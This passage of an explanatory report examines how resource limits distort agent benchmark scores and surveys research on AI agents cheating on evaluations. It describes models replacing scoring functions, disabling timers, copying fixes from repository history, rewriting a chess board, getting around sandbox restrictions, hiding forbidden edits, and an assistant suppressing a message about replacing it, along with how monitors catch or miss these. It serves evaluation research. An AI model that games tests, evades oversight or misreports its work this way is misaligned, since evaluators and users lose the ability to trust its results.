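Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded, more than half of this gain must have come from runs that would not have counted as infrastructure errors under the tighter cap. The benchmark had become easier because agents had enough memory to install large packages, start demanding programs and run big test suites.

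A lack of memory can look like a lack of ability. In one task, an agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing several large data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. The scorer then records a failure, just as it would for an agent that didn't know how to fit the network. Other models stay within the limit by writing the mathematics themselves using only the programming language's standard library.

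If the kernel kills only the installer, the cause is even harder to spot. The agent may keep retrying the installation until it runs out of time. Unless the evaluator checks the kernel's count of memory kills, the agent will seem to be struggling with a simple job.

Anthropic accepts that working within a memory limit is a skill, and regards both lean and resource-hungry approaches as legitimate to test. But readers can't tell from a single score which approach the benchmark rewarded. Two models with equal knowledge of statistics could swap places on a leaderboard because one evaluator allowed more memory than another.

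Leaving the killed runs out of the score distorts it in a different way. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts: 60 succeed, 34 fail and 6 end in a memory kill. Its score is 60% if the kills count as failures and about 64% if the evaluator discards them. Since most of the crashed runs in Anthropic's experiment would have failed anyway, the 64% figure would probably be too high. For this reason, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues count every infrastructure failure against the agent in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026).

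### Has anyone repeated the result?

Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models, though the size varied. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming repairs, ten times each. Five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, which makes sense because these tasks use less memory.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon have come closest to an outside replication. They ran 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2, five times with the benchmark's limits on memory and time and five times without them. Removing the limits raised the share of tasks that models solved on a single attempt by roughly 5–10%, which extends the finding beyond Anthropic's models. The researchers lifted both limits together, so their results don't separate the effect of memory from that of time.

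*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and found defects in 28. In 29% of those, the problem was in the environment or its resources. Some tasks' own reference solutions reached the memory or disk limit. Task writers had based the limits on their own resource use, and some had set them too low. The release note for the repaired version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) reports eight tasks with too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

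After the repairs, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, running in the company's Claude Code scaffold, improved by 12.1%. Resources may account for little of that improvement, because most of the repairs fixed other faults, and Buchanan and colleagues found the largest gains among tasks whose instructions had not matched their tests.

In their tests of time limits, two scaffolds running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed by 20 percentage points under the standard limit, and a longer limit closed the gap. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a longer limit reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in quality between scaffolds was a difference in speed. More than half of all failed attempts on the repaired benchmark were timeouts, but that figure is harder to interpret because an agent that is hopelessly stuck also runs out of time.

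When the developer's servers are busy, the model's replies take longer and use up more of the time allowed. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect.

Differences of this size matter because top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings. This threshold is a rule of thumb from one company's data, and Buchanan and colleagues' results suggest it is too low for comparing scaffolds under a tight time limit.

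### Room for agents against room on the machine

Anthropic's remedy is to set each task's memory cap above the amount the system reserves for it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use and narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a cap of three times the recommended amount met both conditions.

This conflicts with the safest way to fill a machine, which is to reserve each sandbox's full cap. In the earlier example, 56 GB was enough for 14 sandboxes capped at 4 GB. If the cap rises to 12 GB, an evaluator who reserves all of it can run only four sandboxes. An evaluator who keeps reserving 4 GB can still run 14, but the sandboxes could together try to use 168 GB, and the host could run out of memory. Evaluators therefore have to either pay for more machines or accept some risk that one sandbox's spike will disrupt the others.

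Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, and the researcher who wrote Anthropic's study ran the calibration experiments. Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that would not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, although Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes does. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Anthropic's Opus 5, and it also struggled to stay within the separate limit on output length.

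## How have agents tampered with tests, scorers and task files?

Crashing a sandbox rarely gains an agent anything, but copying an answer or changing a test can earn it full marks. The public record has many more cases of such copying and tampering than of exhausted machines. These cases involved the stored answers, the scoring code, the clock, the task itself or the judgement of a model that grades the work. In each case, the evaluator had assumed that the agent couldn't reach that part or would leave it alone.

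In some of these cases, an agent cheated without being told to. In others, researchers built an exploit to prove that a benchmark had a weakness. Those cases don't show that any agent has used the weakness on its own.

### Answers within reach

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software bugs that programmers have already fixed, and gives them the code as it stood before the fix. In 2025, according to CAISI's *Background*, users of the benchmark discovered that agents were searching the code repository's history and finding changes from after the date of the task. Evaluators had assumed that agents couldn't get the fix because they were given the earlier code.

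CAISI then searched its own records and found that in some runs Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed later changes, including one to the tests for the bug it was fixing, but never the official fix. The developers of another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the repository history.

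Agents have also used internet access to find solutions. CAISI allowed it on SWE-benchVerified so that agents could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used it to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. CAISI also ran Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string. Competitors had published walkthroughs of many of them. GPT-5 used a walkthrough to solve a challenge three times, and o3 did so once. Agents also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

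An agent that answers questions by searching the web can come across a benchmark's answers without looking for them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, noticed this in agents' logs at the data company Scale AI. Some of the pages the agents retrieved were on Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks together with their answers. According to the paper's conference abstract, this happened for about 3% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA.

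According to Scale AI's summary of *Search-Time Data Contamination*, when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15%, but only on the contaminated questions. CAISI writes just that performance fell by about 15%, which sounds like a drop in the whole score. If the drop was 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions, the whole score would fall by less than half a point. Blocking one site also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers found signs that other sites leaked answers.

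Agents tried harder to get answers in 2026. Rogero (2026) collects several cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Anthropic found that its model Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, and then looked for the answer key online. It found and decoded the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some ways of reaching GitHub, a code-hosting site, agents tried to get around the block. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

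The coding-tool company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known fixes that Opus had retrieved instead of working out. CAISI found only a handful of cases, but Cursor's much higher figure depends on how well the reviewing model can tell copying from reasoning.

### Tests and scoring code

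When an agent's solution runs in the same program as the scorer, it can interfere with the scoring. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 often interfered in this way. On a task built around programming-contest problems, it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success. On another task, it changed how the program compared values, so that any output counted as equal to the correct answer.

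METR tested an early version of o3 on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the agent could read the entire scoring function, and on one RE-Bench task o3 cheated in every run. METR saw similar results with the released version.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* overstates these figures, citing METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Multiplying 0.7% by 43 gives about 30%, so the number probably describes only o3 on RE-Bench. METR did see Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat, but says it has not measured the overall frequency across models.

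METR noticed the RE-Bench cases because some scores were implausibly high. It then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating this way, and found many more attempts, most of which had gone unnoticed because they failed. Because HCAST scores can't exceed 1, METR had another model flag suspicious HCAST runs for people to check. It also tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older model. Together they found five cases, but the search for high scores missed two of them and the flagging model missed one. METR therefore thinks its counts may be serious underestimates.

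CAISI found five models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, but every attempt failed because the scorer restored the original tests before using them. OpenAI's o4-mini had more success by changing the program under test. In five tasks, it removed existing checks or added special handling for the cases the tests covered. In one of these tasks, a bug made an internal check fail when the program's data overlapped. The task description suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check instead, and the tests passed.

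CAISI reports this in 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. That percentage appears to pool five models with 498 runs each, but all five cases came from o4-mini, so the share for o4-mini alone is about 1%.

To find these cases, CAISI gave other language models each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and that CAISI reported detections that averaged at least 5. People then checked every instance of successful cheating. This check makes false positives unlikely but doesn't catch cases the models missed, and Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds.

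### The clock and other measuring instruments

Some tasks require fast code, so the evaluator has to time the code as well as check its answer. Many of these tasks involve kernels, which are small programs that each perform one calculation on a graphics processor (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Scoring relies on the timer covering all the work and on only correct kernels getting credit for their speed.

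On one METR task, o3 wrote a kernel that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. o3 also stopped the timer from waiting for the graphics processor to finish, so the result appeared correct and almost instantaneous.

In the best-known case of this kind, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, a system that uses language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to improve them. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors.) The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation.

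Sakana's "AI CUDA Engineer" found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that skips the calculation can be very fast. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce the claimed speeds, and Sakana issued a correction, which the technology site Hackster quotes in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana acknowledged that a system combining evolution with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

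The evolutionary search makes it hard to say how deliberate this was. Nobody asked the system to cheat, but one variant could have avoided the check by chance, without any model planning it. The search would then have kept that variant for its apparent speed and built on it, much as the tic-tac-toe program came to win by crashing its opponents.

The agent that reset its machine's time during training at OpenAI remains the clearest public case of a change to the clock itself.

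### The task or the opponent

An agent can also change the situation being scored without altering the scorer. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would cheat when they couldn't win fairly. The researchers asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them, and gave each model a scratchpad for its reasoning. They ran hundreds of trials per model between 10 January and 13 February 2025.

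According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials against the chess engine Stockfish and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one game, o1-preview was losing and wrote in its scratchpad that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position of the pieces to give itself a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some models also turned to Stockfish itself for help.

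Only o1-preview and R1 tried to cheat without a hint from the researchers. Of the other five models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after being given one. Palisade regards its percentages as approximate because developers change models without announcing it. The researchers left out early tests of o1-preview, which showed higher rates of cheating than later ones. R1 may have underperformed because heavy demand on DeepSeek's servers limited its time to think.

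CAISI's cases of models crashing a target server come from its private version of CVE-Bench. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability and prove it by causing a specified effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The scorer checks only for the effect, on the assumption that the agent can't cause it any other way. Opus 4 and four OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o) caused the effect without using the vulnerability, and several models discovered the same loopholes independently. These runs made up 4.8% of the benchmark's logs, by far the highest share on any benchmark CAISI reviewed.

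In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with a flood of random data, so at least one of these crashes involved exhausting a resource.

On both CVE-Bench and Cybench, models edited a copy of the target's code that the evaluator had given them to study. CAISI presumes that they were trying to weaken the real server, but it ran separately, so the edits didn't affect it.

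### The judgement of a model

When a language model grades work, attackers can influence the grade by adding text written for that purpose, as Raina, Liusie and Gales showed in 2024. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* treats this vulnerability as one of eight classes of benchmark flaw. Most of the flaws it found in this class were among the less serious, and none of its main exploits relied on one. Even for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark that partly uses a model as judge, it relied on leaked answers and loose text matching instead.

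All of that comes from researchers attacking judges on purpose. Rogero recalls an older case, from a collection by researchers at DeepMind, in which nobody prompted the deception. A simulated robot claw was supposed to grab a ball, but in training it learned to hover in front of the ball, which fooled the human judge into thinking it had succeeded. METR expects similar behaviour wherever training rewards a model for convincing a judge.

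A misleading report of finished work would be harder to notice than an altered test. Anyone with the right expertise can inspect the code of a replaced scoring function, but a misleading report may look just like a good one until somebody checks the work itself. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids model judges altogether and scores its 26 long engineering tasks only on what it can run, simulate or measure.

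### What auditors found in 2026

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* shows how much cheating popular benchmarks would have allowed. It introduces BenchJack, an auditing system that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and builds an exploit meant to get the highest score without solving any tasks. It can read the benchmark's code beforehand, but the exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

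BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got almost perfect scores on nine of them, and on the tenth, AgentBench, it could cheat on one whole group of tasks. These were the main flaws behind the exploits:

| Main flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Agent and scorer are not properly separated | Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE |
| Scorer trusts results that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
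| Agent can reach the answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Scorer runs code or instructions supplied by the agent | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Scorer matches text too loosely | WebArena |
| Scoring rules leave gaps | MLE-bench |

A few design mistakes caused most of the damage. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. For example, the SWE-bench Verified scorer accepts test results from a container that the agent's changes can influence, so one exploit could make almost every task appear solved.

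The audit establishes that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't by itself prove that the agent solved the tasks. Somebody would have to read the runs to find out. Published scores aren't necessarily fake, because BenchJack had the benchmark's code, a list of known flaws and the sole goal of cheating, while an ordinary agent has a task to do and may never look for flaws.

Before releasing OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues told agents to get high scores without doing the engineering work, and gave some of them the scorer's code. They then ran 14 models eight times on each task without telling them to cheat. Language models reviewed all 2,912 runs, and people checked each finding that counted.

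Attempts to cheat were found in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%, or about 11 of its 208 runs. One model, Inkling, altered the tool that collects an agent's changes in order to hide edits it wasn't allowed to make. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover hidden test cases by guessing the numbers that had generated them. No attempt to tamper with the scorer raised a score, because the scorer ran separately with clean copies of its own code.

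Agents earned a little more credit by exploiting weaknesses in the tasks. When asked to write a program that designs machine parts, some submitted one that returned stored public designs, which scored slightly above the starting point. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any credit. The researchers set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

OWE-Bench is a single benchmark whose creators expected attacks and rejected most candidate tasks, so its 1.3% figure isn't typical of agents elsewhere. But the benchmark shows that current models still try to reach the scorer when they have nothing to gain from it.

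### Were the agents just taking the task literally?

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the chess study's language. In Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, he calls it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it, including rewriting the board. On this view, a simpler explanation is that nobody properly told the models to stick to legal moves.

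METR has the best evidence that misunderstanding the task doesn't explain every case. o3 disavowed the plan to return the scorer's own answer ten times out of ten. If it had misunderstood the task, it should have defended the plan at least occasionally.

METR also tried making the instructions clearer. On one RE-Bench task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of its first responses. Rogero reports that in METR's results, the rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat" and was 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Each version had only 20 runs, so the increase may be chance, but a vague prompt can't explain why o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after being explicitly asked not to.

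People given METR's tasks seem to understand them well enough. They are paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. This comparison slightly favors people, because they have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and in rare cases use them.

The disavowals show only that o3 could recognise a plan as unintended when asked, not that it was thinking about the user's intention when it made the plan. Asking whether a plan is acceptable may also suggest that something is wrong with it. On some tasks, o3 did not disavow its shortcuts. In another set of tests, which Rogero cites, Thaman (2026) found that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

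The objection has to be judged case by case. It is weakest where an agent replaced the scoring function or changed the meaning of "equal", because no sensible reading of a request for working code includes making the scorer pass code that doesn't work.

The case for an innocent explanation is stronger on CVE-Bench. An agent told to make a server stop responding, on a test that expects it to attack things, might reasonably think any attack is acceptable. METR says models may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Programmers also normally look up newer versions of libraries, and CAISI had left internet access on.

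METR left one task out of its list of cheating cases because it couldn't tell whether models were breaking the rule deliberately. The task allows only a small set of mathematical operations, but models often used forbidden ones, which the scorer sometimes failed to detect. The models may have learned that this works, or they may have forgotten the rule partway through.

The chess study falls in between. The scratchpad shows that o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly, so it wasn't confused about the rules of chess. But the assignment could still mean either playing a game of chess or getting a computer to report a win, and the model's note shows that it chose the second reading. Repeating the experiment with an explicit instruction to make only legal moves would test Bergstrom's explanation better than further argument about the word "cheating". Whether or not his explanation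 is right, an evaluator can't judge how well the model plays chess from a win it got by moving the opponent's pieces.

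## How often do agents cheat, and what raises the rate?

Published cheating rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from the tasks researchers chose, the instructions they gave, and what they counted as cheating, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

### AISI's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to hack into a simulated system to find a flag, a hidden string of letters and numbers. The rules limit what the agent may attack. All five models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to.

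| Model | Developer | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These figures come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which also gives the count for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs. With that many runs, chance alone could move each rate by about three percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the three OpenAI models could easily rank differently if AISI repeated the test.

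AISI found the attempts with a monitor, another language model that read each transcript and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor may still miss some attempts, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if misses outnumber false alarms, and AISI gives no figure for either.

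The rates include both successful and failed attempts. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability score. They know of no successful cheating in the published scores, but they could have missed some.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by searching the internet or attacking systems that weren't the target, while Anthropic's more often got around the sandbox's restrictions.

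In the most extreme attempt, on the misconfigured, impossible task, the model tried to get into AISI's own infrastructure and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats, though five models from two companies are too few to rule one out. It concludes that the details of a model's training, including training meant to align it with its developer's intentions, matter a great deal.

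*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more. The researchers took programming tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct result is 2. In the other, the tests require two incompatible results. The researchers told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest solution can't pass, so they could count every pass as cheating without judging transcripts.

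GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. Anthropic's models didn't fit the general pattern, because the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The two findings can both be true because the tests measure different things. AISI's rate includes failed attempts to cheat, while ImpossibleBench's counts only successful ones. Cheating successfully takes skill, especially in a large codebase, so ImpossibleBench could show stronger models cheating more even if all models tried equally often. Stronger models can also solve more of AISI's tasks honestly, which leaves them less reason to cheat, but ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution.

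The same model can cheat at very different rates depending on the test and its conditions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of AISI's runs. On Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems, it cheated 37.5% of the time under one condition and 20.0% under another, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). Both of Anthropic's rates were the lowest among the models it compared.

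Comparisons between successive models from one developer also give mixed results. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with GPT-5.5. But OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the newer model was more likely to go beyond what the user intended. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

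### How often do agents cheat when they could solve the task?

Impossible tasks show what an agent does when it has no honest way to pass. Other researchers have measured cheating on solvable tasks, which are closer to those in ordinary evaluations.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and left most of the tests where the agents could read and edit them. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated 0.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1%. The other nine had faulty tests. For example, one problem has many correct answers, but its test accepts only one arbitrary pair of numbers. On these nine, Codex cheated four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

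Nine problems is a small sample, and the researchers noticed two of them only while reading runs, so the selection may favour problems on which agents had cheated. The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. On another 20.7% of the clear problems, Claude Code submitted rules of thumb that worked on some inputs but didn't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not cheating. Counting it would have raised Claude Code's rate from about 2% to 23%.

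Cheating rates showed no significant trend by model release date. Newer Anthropic reasoning models cheated less than older ones, but the same problems were also easier for them, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

Two sets of tests from May 2026 cover a wider range of work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through logs and speeding up code. The agents could take shortcuts such as inventing an intermediate result or reading the scorer's stored data. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never did so on the standard tasks, while o3 cheated 11.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. The rates for individual task types are less reliable. Each model did ten six-step tasks of each type, or 60 steps, so a single case of cheating would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3%.

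*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designer didn't intend. Five of the paper's eight settings involve no programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording sales that don't qualify. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least sometimes. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

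The rate was much higher in a test with a shortcut built into the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build machine-learning models that scored as high as possible on a public test set. In one task, the same customers or devices appear in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up each one's past results instead of predicting new ones. This raises the public score but doesn't work on a hidden test set with new customers. The researchers judged that agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs.

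Some of these runs may not deserve the label. In half of them, the agent was told to get the best public score, with no mention of valid methods, and looking up a returning customer's history can be good practice. But six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned their method when they used it. DeepSeek V4 Pro often presented it as a successful strategy, which suggests that an agent can notice a shortcut without recognising it as wrong.

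| Study | Can an honest agent pass? | What counts as cheating | Rate by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Usually | An attempt to break the rules or go outside the task | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, strict instructions | No | Passing the altered tests | Up to 76% |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear problems | Yes | Writing in the tests' answers, or changing the tests | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | A prohibited shortcut in the logs | 0% to 13.9% |
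| Prasad and colleagues | Yes, but with a lower public score | A final solution that relies on the shortcut | 20.8% to 76.1% |

A model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of how it will behave on another. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1% in AISI's tests and 50.0% in BAITBENCH. Claude models had some of the lowest rates in other studies, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in BAITBENCH. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest BAITBENCH rate, but that figure is misleading because the agent never recorded an experiment in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did, it cheated 46.8% of the time.

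### Rates for the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

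These results suggest an improvement, but they aren't cheating rates, because the flags cover misaligned behaviour more broadly. Socket, a security company, points out that outside evaluators saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could be due to missed cases. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

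In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine recent coding models in November, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the internet, so the answers weren't available. Nearly every model still looked for them in the project's history, elsewhere on the disk or over the blocked network. Opus 4.8 did so on only one task, a build failure for which checking the installed software was a reasonable step.

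Gui ran each model three times per task and recorded which kinds of search it made in any of those runs, so the study doesn't include a rate per run. It also leaves out OpenAI models because they weren't compatible with Gui's harness.

### Impossible and difficult tasks

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests that one cause of cheating is being given a task the agent can't solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues also say that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

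OpenAI worked this out after the incident, so it is a correlation. An agent stuck on a task may run longer, which gives it more time to find the board. Some of the 198 tasks may also be solvable but too hard for any model so far.

Experiments also link difficulty to cheating. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks by adding data and distractions and tightening the time and memory limits, without changing the opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, though an increase as small as Sonnet 4.5's could be chance.

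Similarly, Gui found that more models tended to try to cheat on the harder tasks, and that no model tried to cheat on two of the easier ones. Gui inferred difficulty from how much a model's scores varied between attempts, rather than measuring it directly.

In Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. This makes sense if agents compare the effort of cheating with the effort of an honest solution. When Thaman made honest work harder, cheating became relatively easier. The ImpossibleBench tasks could not be passed honestly, so a harder original task only meant more code to understand before an agent could cheat.

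### More reasoning and longer runs

The relationship between how much a model reasons and how often it cheats is weak and may not run in one direction. More reasoning could lead a model to reconsider a bad idea or help it find a clever way to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning settings. All six gamed their tasks more at the high setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also gamed at least one task less at the high setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at the high setting.

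OpenAI found that ExploitGym agents with larger reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products allow, were more likely to join the message board. Since OpenAI set the budgets, this link is stronger evidence than the one with unsolved tasks. But the agents weren't independent, because each one that posted on the board made it easier for others to find. Larger budgets also gave agents more time to explore their surroundings, which could explain the link even if the extra reasoning didn't affect their judgement.

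Longer tasks may have a similar effect. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven, each depending on the one before. Cheating rose sharply at a length of five, the first length at which agents faced checks they couldn't run themselves. Thaman thinks uncertainty about these checks makes shortcuts more attractive. With only five chains of each length per model, the exact length at which cheating rises is unclear.

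### Rewards for cheating in training

A model may learn to cheat because cheating earned it a reward during training. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, by comparing its own program's output with the original's. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. The agent that gained administrator rights to set a post's update time was also rewarded.

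OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from past training runs of the models involved in the incident and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Probing of the surrounding systems had also become more common in the training run where OpenAI measured it. Agents did this most often when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken. Faulty tasks are hard to avoid at the scale of OpenAI's training, and the model can learn from each one that going outside the task is rewarded.

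The explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's review of its own records after the fact. OpenAI didn't train a comparison model without rewards for cheating. Models also become more capable during training, so this one might have found more of these routes even if training had never rewarded cheating.

Nishimura-Gasparian and other outside researchers tested four pairs of open models, comparing each original model with a version that developers had trained to reason better using reinforcement learning. Specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. It roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, so the pattern is consistent with models learning specification gaming from those problems.

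Thaman found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly on examples of good answers, cheated 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9%, about 23 times as often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of only 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

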